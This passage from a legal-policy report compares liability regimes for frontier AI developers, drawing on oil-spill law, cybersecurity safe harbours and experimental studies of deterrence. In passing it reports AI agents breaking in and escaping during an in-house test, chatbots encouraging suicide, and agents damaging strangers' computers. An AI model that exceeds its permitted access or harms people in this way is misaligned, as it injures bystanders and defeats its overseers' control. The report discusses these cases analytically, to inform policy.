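Larger companies have generally pleaded guilty or negotiated deferred prosecution agreements, which in Britain need a judge's approval. Rolls-Royce agreed to pay about £497 million in 2017, after its cooperation earned a 50 per cent reduction in the penalty. A company that goes to trial, even with a plausible defence, risks losing such a discount and, if convicted, may lose public contracts. Big companies therefore use the complete defence largely as a bargaining position, and in practice the system they face is closer to the American one of reduced penalties. The fraud defence has had little time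 to reach a jury, since it applies only to crimes committed since September 2025 and large fraud cases usually take years.

### Oil spills

Offshore drilling is a closer analogy than bribery for the risks of frontier AI. In both drilling and AI development, a careful company can still have an accident, a few decisions can cause enormous harm to strangers, and the company knows far more than the victims about what went wrong.

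The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes the operator strictly liable for clean-up costs and damages, with narrow exceptions such as acts of war. For an offshore well, clean-up costs have no cap. The cap on damages was $75 million in 2010, and the government has since raised it for inflation. The operator loses the cap if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety regulation caused the spill, even if a contractor was responsible. It also loses the cap if it fails to report the spill or refuses to help clean up.

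Suppose a spill causes $1 billion in damages apart from the clean-up. An operator whose liability is capped pays $75 million, while one that broke a relevant safety rule pays the full amount. An operator that was merely careless, but broke no rule, keeps the cap. Operators therefore have a strong reason to obey the regulations, but much less reason to take precautions the regulations don't mention. Uncapped clean-up costs partly offset this, because an operator avoids them by preventing a spill.

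Under the Clean Water Act, the government can seek penalties from an owner or operator that did nothing wrong, but gross negligence or wilful misconduct raises the maximum. At the time of the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the maximum was $1,100 per barrel, or $4,300 with gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Within the applicable limit, the judge considers factors including the violator's culpability, its past violations and its efforts to limit the damage.

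#### The Deepwater Horizon rulings

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and left BP's Macondo well leaking oil into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. BP waived the Oil Pollution Act's $75 million cap on damages, so the most famous spill under the Act never really tested the cap.

In September 2014 Judge Carl Barbier ruled that the spill resulted from BP's gross negligence and wilful misconduct. He assigned 67 per cent of the fault to BP, 30 per cent to the rig's owner, Transocean, and 3 per cent to the contractor Halliburton. Among other failures, BP's staff had misread a pressure test that should have warned them the well was not sealed. In January 2015 Barbier found that 3.19 million barrels counted towards the penalty.

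| | Penalty per barrel | Total for 3.19 million barrels |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum without gross negligence | $1,100 | $3.5 billion |
| Maximum with gross negligence | $4,300 | $13.7 billion |
| BP's settlement | about $1,720 | $5.5 billion |
| Anadarko's penalty | $50 | $159.5 million |

The finding of gross negligence raised BP's maximum penalty by about $10.2 billion. BP settled for 40 per cent of the new maximum, which was still $2 billion more than it could have owed without the finding. The penalty was part of a settlement of about $20.8 billion with the federal and state governments, most of it for environmental damage and the states' economic losses.

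Anadarko owned a quarter of the well but did not run it. Judge Barbier found that it bore no blame for the spill but still ordered it to pay $159.5 million, well below the more than $1 billion that the government wanted. This is due-diligence-conditioned liability on a large scale, since the party at fault paid about 34 times as much per barrel, although some of that difference reflects the parties' different roles.

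The rulings also show that a company's liability can depend on whose recklessness the law attributes to it. Judge Barbier held BP responsible for its employees' recklessness when he applied the Clean Water Act. But he concluded that he could not award punitive damages against BP, because the regional appeals court allows them only if the recklessness came from company policy or a manager with policymaking authority. A legislature that raises penalties for reckless AI developers would have to choose between these two rules. Counting any employee's recklessness would give developers a reason to supervise everyone, while the narrower rule would give them a reason to write good policies.

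BP could pay these sums because it was one of the largest companies in the world. The Oil Pollution Act requires offshore operators to show that they can cover between $35 million and $150 million, which is less than 1 per cent of BP's settlement. A small operator that lost the cap on its liability would be unable to pay the damages it owed. Nuclear law requires much more insurance to address this problem.

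### Cybersecurity programmes

Several American states protect companies from lawsuits over stolen personal data if the companies had a recognised cybersecurity programme. Ohio passed the first of these laws in 2018. The laws do not require a programme, and a company without one is subject to the ordinary rules.

| State | What the company gains | Main conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio (2018) | A complete defence to tort claims that poor security caused the breach | A written programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework; no protection from contract claims |
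| Utah (2021) | A similar defence | Unavailable if the company knew of the threat and failed to act on it in reasonable time |
| Connecticut (2021) | No punitive damages | A programme that conforms to a recognised framework; unavailable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Texas (2025) | No punitive damages | Only for businesses with fewer than 250 employees; lighter requirements for the smallest |

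The frameworks come from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and the International Organization for Standardization. Relying on them is an efficient way to write a legal standard, because legislators don't need to understand the technical details and the experts can revise the rules. Ohio gives companies a year to adapt when a framework changes. It also adjusts the requirements to a company's size and resources and the sensitivity of its data.

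Courts still have to decide whether a programme "reasonably conforms". NIST's main framework mostly lists goals, such as detecting intrusions, and leaves companies to choose how to achieve them. A company can therefore have poor security despite an impressive written programme. Ohio's law requires the company to follow its programme as well as write it, but proving that it did so may take as much evidence as an ordinary negligence trial.

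A careful company would often win such a trial anyway. Ohio's defence matters most to a company that followed a framework but that a jury would have considered careless, perhaps because it left out an obvious precaution the framework didn't specify. In that case the victims bear their own losses. Connecticut and Texas avoid this by removing only punitive damages, though the benefit is small for companies that were unlikely to face them. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a broader safe harbour in 2024, saying it could leave consumers' data less secure.

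Utah's law most directly addresses the incentive not to look for problems. A company loses its defence if it ignores a known threat that leads to a breach, and that rule alone would give companies a reason to stay ignorant. Under the law, however, a risk assessment carried out to improve security does not count as notice of a threat, so a company can investigate without automatically endangering its defence. This means a company could learn of a serious weakness from its own assessment, do nothing and still claim the defence, if its programme otherwise met the conditions. An AI safe harbour could protect the decision to test a model without excusing a developer that ignored the results.

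## Laboratory and field studies of how liability changes behaviour

Experiments and field studies both find that liability usually makes people more careful, though by less than the economic model predicts. In experiments, researchers choose the liability rule and observe what each participant spends on safety, but the participants are mostly students with a few euros at stake. Field studies follow real companies and doctors, who have far more to lose, but researchers can rarely see how careful they are and have to infer it from spills, leaks or injuries. Neither kind of study provides much evidence on how much liability should be reduced for careful parties.

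### Finding the right level of care

*An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (Kornhauser and Schotter, 1990) was the first well-known test of strict liability against negligence. Participants decided how much to spend on making an accident less likely, knowing which rule would determine what they paid if one happened. In theory, both rules lead to the same spending if the negligence standard is set at the efficient level.

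In a survey of early experiments in law and economics, McAdams (1998) reports that participants under strict liability spent too much on care at first and too little later, while those under negligence stayed closer to the optimum. In *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013) report that care under negligence hardly changed over 35 rounds, provided that the legal standard was at or not far above the efficient level.

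A plausible explanation is that a negligence standard gives people a specific level of care to aim for. Under strict liability, they have to work out the best level themselves, and a few rounds without an accident might persuade them that they are wasting money. If so, a discount that starts at the right threshold could keep developers from growing complacent. But participants also complied when the standard was somewhat too strict, as Shavell's model predicts, so developers would probably follow a badly chosen threshold too.

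Injurers in the experiment lost money when they caused an accident, but no one else was harmed. Every participant also faced some kind of liability, so the results can't show how much care people would have taken without it. In a 1992 follow-up, the risk depended on the precautions of two participants. McAdams reports that the results mostly matched the theory, except that the negligence rule worked better when careless victims lost their claims.

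### Injurers who can't pay in full

Angelova and colleagues added both missing elements, a real victim and a group without liability. They recruited 192 students at the University of Jena for six sessions of 32. To make the money feel like the participants' own, the researchers had students add two-digit numbers for five minutes and admitted the 30 in each session with the most correct answers to the main experiment.

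Each injurer then had 40 units, worth about €6.70, and was paired with a victim who had either 30 or 50. In every round there was a 5 per cent chance of an accident that would wipe out the victim's money. The injurer could pay one unit to reduce this to 1 per cent. There were two phases of five rounds. Everyone made decisions as an injurer and found out only at the end of each phase which participants had actually been injurers.

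The researchers chose the numbers so that a purely selfish person would never pay for safety without liability and would always pay under either liability rule. The table shows how often participants actually paid.

| Rule | Victim had 30 units | Victim had 50 units |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 47% | 53% |
| Strict liability | 68% | 64% |
| Negligence | 69% | 72% |

Liability clearly made a difference, but a much smaller one than the predicted jump from 0 to 100 per cent. The small gap between strict liability and negligence could easily be due to chance, which supports the standard model and contradicts Kornhauser and Schotter. However, participants here could only choose between care and no care, so they could not take slightly too much or too little care, which is how behaviour under the two rules had differed in the earlier experiment.

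Many participants paid for safety even when they had nothing to lose, and mistaken choices don't explain this. Angelova and colleagues fitted a model in which participants act against their own preferences about 15 per cent of the time, and estimated that 41 per cent of those without liability still wanted to pay. Participants who described themselves as more selfish paid less often when there was no liability, but self-described selfishness made no clear difference under the two liability rules. So liability seems mainly to have changed the behaviour of people who would otherwise have ignored the victim.

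Too little care under liability is harder to interpret. When the victim had 30 units, a strictly liable injurer who paid one unit for safety reduced expected damages by 1.2 units, for a net gain of 0.2 units, or about three euro cents. Some participants may not have thought that worth working out, whereas a company deciding whether to spend $40 million on safety would presumably do the calculation.

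The experiment is best known for its result on insolvency, which was that injurers took about as much care when they could not fully compensate the victim as when they could. The victim lost 50 units, and the insolvent injurers had at most 40. Theory predicts this result for these amounts, although *Efficiency of sharing liability rules*, a later experiment on accidents with several injurers, calls it striking. One unit of safety spending reduces the risk by four percentage points, so it is worthwhile for a strictly liable injurer with at least 25 units to lose, and every injurer had at least 35.

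The judgment-proof problem would have appeared only if the injurers had been poorer. Under negligence, paying for safety removes the whole 5 per cent risk of having to pay damages, so it is worthwhile for injurers with at least 20 units. Injurers with between 20 and 25 units should therefore take care under negligence but not under strict liability. The experiment did not test this range, which is the one that matters for Ramakrishnan's argument that negligence works better for developers facing catastrophic liability.

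### A law that applies half the time

In *Laws and Norms*, Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019) studied how people behave when the expected penalty is too small to deter a selfish person. Their 196 participants, in Québec and Strasbourg, played 20 rounds in groups of four that changed every round.

In each round, participants chose between a harmless action that earned them 6 units and a harmful one that earned them 14, 16, 20 or 22 units, depending on luck, but cost each of the other three players 4 units. Since the harmful action did 12 units of damage and the harmless one earned 6, the harmful action made the group better off only if it earned more than 18. Under strict liability, a player who chose the harmful action always owed 12 units. Under negligence, the player owed this only when the action had earned 14 or 16. The computer enforced these rules every time in some sessions and only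 half the time in others.

Without liability, participants chose the harmful action 88 per cent of the time when it earned 14 units and 97 per cent when it earned 16. The table shows the figures under liability.

| Rule | Earned 14 | Earned 16 | Earned 20 | Earned 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, always enforced | 9.5% | 18.3% | 83.2% | 91.3% |
| Negligence, always enforced | 15.0% | 15.0% | 94.0% | 97.0% |
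| Strict liability, enforced half the time | 41.8% | 63.9% | 83.7% | 96.8% |
| Negligence, enforced half the time | 54.3% | 75.2% | 99.1% | 98.9% |

The sessions with half enforcement are the most relevant to discounts. For someone who cares only about average winnings, owing 12 units half the time is the same as a 50 per cent discount every time. The harmful action was still more profitable, since a gain of 14 units minus average damages of 6 left the player with 8 units, compared with 6 for the alternative. The standard model therefore predicts no deterrence, but strict liability cut the rate of harmful choices from 88 to 42 per cent.

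Deffains and colleagues conclude that legal liability makes people care more about others. In their simplest estimates, participants without liability treated a one-unit loss to someone else as equivalent to losing 0.28 units themselves. This rose to 0.37 under negligence and 0.50 under strict liability. In a fuller analysis that allows for differences between individuals, the figures are roughly 0.25, 0.53 and 0.57, and the difference between the two liability rules is no longer statistically significant. The evidence that strict liability has a stronger moral effect than negligence is therefore weak.

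If companies behaved the same way, the economic model would overstate how much a flat discount weakens care. But companies may well behave differently. The participants were individuals who had just taken money from people in the same session, whereas managers who answer to shareholders set a company's safety budget. A reliable 50 per cent discount might also feel more like permission than an even chance of paying in full would.

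Strict liability also discouraged some harmful actions that were good for the group. When such an action earned 20 units, participants chose it only about 83 per cent of the time under strict liability, compared with at least 94 per cent under negligence, even though it remained the more profitable choice after they had paid for all the damage. This gives some support to Ramakrishnan's worry that strictly liable developers would withhold useful things. However, with full enforcement, participants who avoided the action gave up only two units, or about five euro cents, and the gap between the two rules was smaller when the action earned 22.

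The harm in this experiment was certain, so participants could choose whether to cause it but could not take precautions to make it less likely. The results are therefore better evidence of how liability affects people's willingness to engage in a harmful activity than of how it affects the care they take.

### Blame, and where the money goes

At the end of each round, Deffains and colleagues let participants assign disapproval points to one another. The points were free for the first ten rounds. After that, each one cost both the sender and the recipient half a unit. Participants disapproved of anyone they believed had caused harm, even if the action had made the group better off. People who had fully compensated their victims received about as much disapproval as those who had paid nothing. After being criticised for a harmful choice, participants were less likely to repeat it.

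This pressure remains when the law excuses a careful party. A developer that met every condition of a safe harbour, and so owed nothing, could still lose customers and staff after an accident. But participants in the experiment learned after every round how many of the others had caused harm and, under a liability rule, who had to pay for it. The public may take much longer to find out what an AI company did.

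In *Unpacking Negligence Liability*, Eisenberg and Engel tried to separate the reasons why negligence liability changes behaviour. A court that finds someone negligent identifies the standard, blames the defendant for breaking it and orders payment. As Deffains and colleagues summarise the results, each of these had its own effect, and the effects added up. The standard and the blame affected behaviour even when there was no human victim. A discount on damages removes only part of the payment, so by this account a court would keep much of the deterrent if it cut the damages but still announced that the defendant had fallen short.

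In a series of experiments reported in *Fines versus Damages*, Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach (2024) found that participants invested less in care when they would have to pay a fine to a good cause after an accident than when they would have to pay the same amount to the victim. Standard theory predicts no difference, because it assumes that injurers don't care who receives their payment. Perhaps participants felt less guilty when the money went to a good cause.

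If, as in this finding, the duty to compensate a victim motivates people more than an equal fine does, then replacing part of the compensation with a fine that funds a worthy cause would make people somewhat less careful, even with the total unchanged. A lower fine also doesn't reduce what the victim receives. Together, these points are a modest reason to keep compensation whole and apply any discount to the fine. But it is unclear whether a large company would care where its money went.

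### Companies that can avoid the bill

The field evidence on insolvency is much stronger than the laboratory evidence, and it supports Shavell's prediction that parties take less care when they couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause.

The economists Anna Alberini and David Austin studied American state laws that made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up hazardous waste. States adopted these laws at different times, so they could compare toxic chemical spills across states and years. They did not find a simple, general fall in spills. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (2002) reports patterns suggesting that companies had partly escaped strict liability by leaving risky work to smaller firms with few assets to lose.

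They recognised that their comparison was weakened because states did not adopt strict liability at random. A state with a serious pollution problem had more reason to adopt it, so strict liability could look ineffective because it was most common where spills were most likely. The apparent shift towards small firms is still an important warning, since rich AI developers might respond to strict liability in the same way.

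In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court limited when a parent company has to pay for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. The ruling changed the law only in some regions of the country, because courts in the others already gave parent companies similar protection. In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel compared subsidiaries in the two sets of regions before and after the ruling. They found that stronger protection for parents increased subsidiaries' toxic emissions by 5 to 9 per cent.

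The increase seems to have come from lower investment in pollution control rather than higher production, meaning that the companies reduced their care level while their activity level stayed about the same. This is direct evidence against giving every company the same relief, because the parents gained protection without having to do anything in return. The evidence can't show what would have happened if the Court had protected only the parents of subsidiaries with good pollution controls.

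Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) examines the opposite change, in which Texas began to require oil and gas producers to post a bond. The bond would cover at least part of the cost if a producer went bankrupt and left polluted land behind. Producers came under the rule at different times, for reasons that had little to do with their safety. About 6 per cent left the market immediately, mostly small companies that tended to have poor environmental records. Environmental outcomes improved sharply.

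Shavell's model predicts this result, including the exclusion of some companies. In Texas, the excluded companies were disproportionately the ones that caused trouble, but there is no obvious reason to expect the AI companies with the least money to be the most careless.

### Insurance for leaking fuel tanks

Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White tested whether insurers can make their customers more careful. Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, which sometimes leak into the water supply. Many American states set up public funds to pay for clean-up, and these generally charged owners the same whether their tanks were old and rusting or new and well protected. Michigan closed its fund to new claims in the 1990s, so owners had to turn to private insurers, which charged more for riskier tanks.

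*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011) compares Michigan with neighbouring states over 14 years and estimates that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20 per cent. That meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks in Michigan over eight years, which saved over $400 million in clean-up costs and environmental damage.

Trout lists premiums based on individual risk, deductibles, monitoring and refusing cover as tools insurers can use to counter the carelessness that insurance encourages. He also describes "charity hazard", in which the prospect of a government bailout makes companies less careful. Michigan's tank owners moved from something close to a permanent bailout to premiums that were lower for safer tanks, so the study can't separate the effect of better pricing from that of ending the subsidy.

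A lower premium for a safer fuel tank is a kind of due-diligence discount that owners receive every year, whether or not their tank leaks. It therefore avoids a problem with discounts on damages, which become less valuable as accidents become rarer. Fuel tanks are much easier to insure than AI models because there are thousands of them, they leak often enough for insurers to learn which kinds are dangerous, and inspectors can check a tank's age and lining.

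### Leniency for companies that report themselves

The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets unusually explicit conditions for reducing fines. Under its audit policy, introduced in 1995, a company that discovers a violation through an audit or a compliance system, reports it promptly and fixes it can avoid all of the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the offence. A company that finds the violation some other way but meets the other conditions can avoid 75 per cent of that part. The EPA can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rules.

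Michael Toffel and Jodi Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) examined whether companies that used the policy really policed themselves. Companies that reported violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance compared with similar companies that had not. Regulators also inspected them less often afterwards, and Toffel and Short conclude that this leniency was justified.

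This supports Arlen and Kraakman's case for rewarding companies that look for wrongdoing. It is weaker evidence that the reward caused the improvement, because managers who had already decided to clean up would also be more likely to report their company's violations. *Coerced Confessions*, an earlier article by the same researchers, found that companies were more likely to report violations if regulators had recently inspected or penalised them. The effectiveness of leniency therefore seems to depend on a credible threat of being caught, much as the formula for reporting a concealed AI test result suggested.

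Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) compared violations that companies reported under the EPA's self-audit policy with ones the agency found itself. The self-reported violations tended to be minor, such as missing paperwork. Companies may have reported them to build goodwill without admitting anything serious, or because their audits found no serious problems. An AI regulator could face the same uncertainty if developers reported many trivial incidents and few alarming test results.

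### Doctors and the standard of care

Medicine provides the best evidence on what happens when the law changes the required level of care. American courts traditionally compared a doctor with other doctors in the same area, so a doctor could be excused for careless treatment if it was common locally. Many states later adopted a national standard. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (2016), Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena used this change to study the quality of hospital treatment.

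Researchers found signs that treatment improved where a new legal standard demanded better care than local doctors had been giving. They found no decline in quality where the change arguably allowed worse care, or after states capped damages for pain and suffering.

The improvement fits the economic prediction that people move towards a threshold if liability depends on reaching it. The lack of a decline fits less well, since the same theory predicts that people will take less care when the threshold is lowered. Doctors probably have other reasons not to give worse treatment, such as professional pride, hospital rules and concern for their patients. Once a safety practice has become routine, reducing the legal penalty for abandoning it may have little effect. It is hard to say whether the same would be true of AI developers, whose practices are newer and whose potential victims are mostly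 strangers.

Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied complete immunity in *Defensive Medicine* (2019). Active-duty members of the American armed forces cannot sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, but their families can, and service members themselves can sue over treatment in civilian hospitals. When some military hospitals closed, patients moved to civilian ones for reasons unrelated to their health. By comparing these groups, Frakes and Gruber found suggestive evidence that immunity reduced spending on hospital care by about 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients.

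So some of the care doctors provide because of the threat of lawsuits may not be worth its cost. Calfee and Craswell's model predicts this when courts apply an uncertain standard and a little extra care greatly improves a defendant's chances. But such a study could easily miss a rare injury. Similarly, if an AI developer cut safety spending by 5 per cent, the cut might make no visible difference in ordinary years but remove the precaution that would have prevented a catastrophe.

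The military rule protects careless and careful doctors alike, so it does not reward diligence. Maine tried something closer to a safe harbour in the 1990s, when it let doctors in four specialties defend themselves by showing that they had followed official guidelines. Defendants used the defence so rarely that the programme provided little evidence about whether it improved care.

### Testing different discounts

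None of these experiments or field studies varies the size of a liability discount for precautions against rare, catastrophic harm. The main theoretical claim about such discounts therefore remains untested. According to that claim, a discount does not benefit a judgment-proof party until it removes nearly all of the party's liability.

A simple version of the test would need small changes to the Jena experiment. Suppose an injurer has 22 units and the victim has 50, and the experimenter offers a discount on damages to injurers who have paid one unit for safety. An injurer who takes no care has a 5 per cent chance of losing everything, an average loss of 1.10 units. The table shows the theory's predictions for different discounts.

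| Discount for taking care | Amount owed after an accident | Average cost of taking care | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1.21 | No care |
| 50% | 25 | 1.21 | No care |
| 90% | 5 | 1.05 | Care |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 | Care |

A 50 per cent discount should have no effect, because an injurer who has spent one of its 22 units on care can pay only 21 with or without it. If participants still took more care with this discount, that would suggest that discounts also signal what the law expects, as liability did in the study by Deffains and colleagues. The experiment would need much higher stakes than the original, since the 90 per cent discount makes care cheaper by only a twentieth of a unit, less than one euro cent at the exchange rate used in Jena.

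Even with higher stakes, students would face accidents as often as once in 20 rounds. In Jena, they also learned after every round how many others had just had an accident. People who never see an accident may come to treat a small risk as no risk, and an hour-long laboratory session can't reproduce years without a disaster.

Of the policies studied in the field, the EPA's audit policy comes closest to testing how the size of a penalty reduction affects behaviour, because it offers reductions of both 75 and 100 per cent. But companies' own conduct determines which reduction they get, so a simple comparison of the two groups would mix the effect of the larger reduction with the differences between the companies. The policy also excludes violations that cause serious actual harm.

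## Strict or fault-based liability for AI developers: arguments, lawsuits and incidents

No experiment has tested how a liability discount affects precautions against rare catastrophes, so the dispute about frontier developers rests mostly on legal argument. In 2026, Weil argued for strict liability for frontier AI, and Ramakrishnan defended negligence. Lawsuits over chatbots and a break-in by AI agents that OpenAI was testing give some idea of how their arguments would work in practice.

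### Harm that no known precaution would have prevented

In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a manuscript from July 2026, Weil argues that negligence law has a gap that matters a great deal for AI. Courts usually ask which extra precaution the defendant should have taken. But some failures, according to a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". Weil says that if nobody knew of a precaution that would have worked, a court can't find the developer negligent, however dangerous it was to build the model. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) supports his premise, saying that AI can act in ways nobody intended even after developers have taken every available measure, whereas dynamite does harm within predictable limits.

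Ramakrishnan replies that the developer could have declined to release the model. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground. Lord Reid said that if people can't play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. Judges in California tell jurors only that they must decide what a reasonably careful person would have done, and don't mention the economists' distinction between care and activity. A developer that told jurors it had no way to make its model safe would probably lose, and might also owe punitive damages.

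This is persuasive as an account of what courts are allowed to do, but both precedents set demanding tests. The woman in *Bolton v. Stone* lost because players had hit balls out of the ground only about six times in thirty years, and the judges thought so small a risk was reasonable. And a model that helps millions of people isn't too harmful for anyone to use, even if it occasionally does something terrible.

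A court can find the release itself negligent only by comparing the remaining risk with all of the model's benefits. Suppose the benefits are $500 million after subtracting the cost of all known precautions. If the expected harm with those precautions is still $800 million, the release is unreasonable, and a court that knew both figures could find it negligent. If the expected harm is $300 million, the release is worthwhile, and the only disagreement is about who should bear the losses. So in principle, negligence can stop the same releases that strict liability would stop.

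Nobody can estimate the risk of unpredictable behaviour well. Experts might put the expected harm anywhere from $100 million to $1 billion, so a victim who has to prove that it was probably above $500 million could easily fail. Under strict liability the court needs no estimate, because the developer makes its own and pays if that estimate is wrong.

Weil also argues that negligence enforces only well-established precautions, so it gives developers little reason to invent new ones. Defenders of negligence largely concede this. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, says that a reasonable developer would not have to adopt research that isn't yet established in practice. Ramakrishnan's argument about release partly answers the objection, because a developer that couldn't reasonably release a model today has a motive to find a method that would make it releasable, but that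 motive lasts only until the model can reasonably be released.

Ramakrishnan adds that he found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers in the cases he found all said they had taken reasonable precautions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a developer in Weil's scenario would also say it had taken reasonable precautions. California has since barred defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for the harm, but they can still argue that they were careful.

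### Is frontier development abnormally dangerous?

Weil proposes treating frontier AI development as courts treat blasting, as an abnormally dangerous activity subject to strict liability. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, has published two tests for such activities. The newer test excludes any activity in common use, while under the older test how common the activity is is one of six factors.

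Very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so the activity is uncommon now. Ramakrishnan expects this to change as dangerous capabilities spread. He quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that Chinese open-source models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. Even so, a few dozen developers would not make frontier training common in the way that driving is, since blasting still qualifies for strict liability even though many firms use explosives.

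His other doctrinal objection is stronger. Courts have generally applied this kind of strict liability to people who use dangerous things and have refused to extend it to sellers. A gun manufacturer, for example, isn't strictly liable when a buyer shoots someone. A developer whose customer misuses a model looks a lot like the manufacturer. But a developer that runs a dangerous model on its own computers is using it, so the objection doesn't apply to a company whose agents escape during an in-house test.

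Some AI safety researchers also oppose strict liability. They point out that judges had seen the damage done by explosives and burst reservoirs before imposing strict liability for them, whereas AI has not yet caused a catastrophe and experts disagree about whether it will. This is a good reason for a court to hesitate. A legislature doesn't have to wait for a disaster, although it may find strict liability hard to pass while experts disagree. The researchers also think it unfair to hold a developer liable however careful it was, when nobody can guarantee how a model will behave. But somebody has to bear the loss, and the victim couldn't guarantee the model's behaviour either. The researchers would prefer negligence with the burden of proof on the developer. This would remove most of the unfairness to careful developers, at least those that keep good records, and spare victims from having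 to prove negligence, the hardest part of their case.

A narrower proposal would impose strict liability only for dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can define them, because a model that can attack a power grid on its own differs only in degree from one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, or one that can find flaws only in simple code. He thinks courts would end up weighing risks and benefits, as they do under negligence.

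A statute could avoid much of this problem by specifying which accidents trigger strict liability, rather than which capabilities do, because courts are better at measuring deaths and financial losses than at classifying software. Trout, for example, would limit strict liability to a narrow set of catastrophic accidents outside ordinary product liability. Parties would still dispute accidents near the threshold, and negligence law would have to cover everything below it.

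### Benefits that the developer doesn't collect

Ramakrishnan's main policy objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm their models cause, while they receive only part of the benefit. He imagines a model that teaches a novice enough programming to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet, and a university that carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases, which leads to a patient's misdiagnosis. The original developer would be liable in both cases under a rule that covered every misuse or modification. Because general-purpose models have so many uses, the developer could not foresee all the risks, and insurers would struggle to price them.

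These two examples defeat a completely general rule, but not the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, which covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. A blasting firm is strictly liable for flying rock, but if its lorry hits a parked car, the ordinary rules for drivers apply. Teaching someone to program is not abnormally dangerous on any sensible definition. Weil himself accepts that a developer shouldn't pay when its connection to the harm is too remote, as when a published model helps rivals catch up and another company then rushes out something unsafe.

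A third example is harder to answer. A medical chatbot suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and the patient dies. Suppose the chatbot's advice prevents 100 deaths a year and causes 10, and courts award $10 million for each death. At that value, the deaths prevented are worth $1 billion a year, while strict liability would cost the developer $100 million a year for the deaths caused. If the service earns only $50 million a year after other expenses, the developer will close it, and 90 more people will die each year. Under negligence, the developer could keep it open as long as it took reasonable care.

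One possible reply is that patients should be willing to pay more for a service worth $1 billion to them, which would let the developer cover its liability and stay in business. That works badly when patients can't afford the price or can't tell how good the advice is, so the case for negligence seems fairly strong for advice to users. It is weaker when a company's software agent damages a stranger's computers while doing profitable work for paying customers, because the customers' payments already reflect most of the benefit but don't account for the stranger's loss.

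Some benefits reach people who never pay for them. If a developer publishes a model that can find security flaws, defenders might gain more than attackers, though Ramakrishnan acknowledges that nobody knows whether they will. Vaccines are a more established example, since they also protect people who don't take them. He says that liability, including strict product liability, has probably driven some vaccines off the market or reduced their production. Congress responded by shielding manufacturers from most lawsuits and setting up a fund for people injured by vaccines. That precedent supports protecting a valuable industry as long as victims are still compensated. Ramakrishnan sees a case for public compensation if AI transforms the economy, but he doubts that it should be tied to tort suits or limited to injuries caused by AI.

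### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

Ramakrishnan's proposal to let juries infer negligence from a flagrant malfunction extends a practice that courts already follow, for example when a new product fails in a way that suggests a defect. He suggests that a malfunction could be defined as behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, that violates a clear expectation of safety, or that goes against the developer's own specific intentions for the model. Some developers publish those intentions in long documents, which makes the last definition fairly easy to apply, but using it would also give developers a reason to write vaguer documents.

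The inference would help victims who can't find an expert on the developer's conduct, because they could reach the jury without one. They would still have to show that the model caused their injuries. Most of the relevant expertise is inside the AI companies. Many outside testers used to work at these companies and may still own shares in them, and they depend on the companies for access to the models.

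Malfunctions are stronger evidence of carelessness when careful developers have far fewer of them. Take two developers with equally popular chatbots, one careful and one careless. If the careless developer's chatbot encourages suicide three times as often, there is a 75 per cent chance that any given incident came from it. If it does so only 10 per cent more often, the chance is about 52 per cent. With enough conversations, even a very reliable chatbot will eventually say something appalling.

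The inference is therefore strongest where known precautions work well, and weakest for the failures that worry Weil, which careful and careless developers suffer at similar rates. Reversing the burden of proof after a malfunction suits the difficult cases better because the developer must produce evidence about its precautions and the jury doesn't have to guess, though a developer that proves it was careful still owes the victim nothing.

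### Reasonable care or customary care

Choi defends negligence because it directs attention to the people who build AI systems. He argues that strict liability and product liability let engineers distance themselves from the harm by treating it as a feature of the technology. He also doubts that strict liability would make AI much safer if developers don't know how to prevent harm at a reasonable cost, because it would then only be a penalty. A penalty can still discourage a release, though, and Choi accepts that people who think AI isn't ready for the public should prefer strict liability.

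Choi is unsure what "reasonable" should mean in a field with so little agreement. NIST, the American standards agency, lists principles such as safety and fairness in its AI Risk Management Framework, but it leaves the choice of thresholds to human judgment and admits that experts don't agree on how to measure these principles. Choi suggests that courts could apply the standard they use for doctors and lawyers, who are liable only if they depart from an established practice in their profession. Under that standard, a doctor who follows a recognised minority school of thought is not liable, even if most colleagues disagree.

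Judging developers by industry custom would give them room to try different methods, but it would let a small, competitive industry set its own standard. If every company cuts its safety testing to a week because its rivals have, a week becomes the custom. Under the ordinary standard, a jury could find the whole industry careless. Choi thinks customary care would still catch obviously unacceptable practices, and he wants someone to compile a list of the worst ones. Such a list would be a useful minimum, but following industry custom would be a poor condition for a discount.

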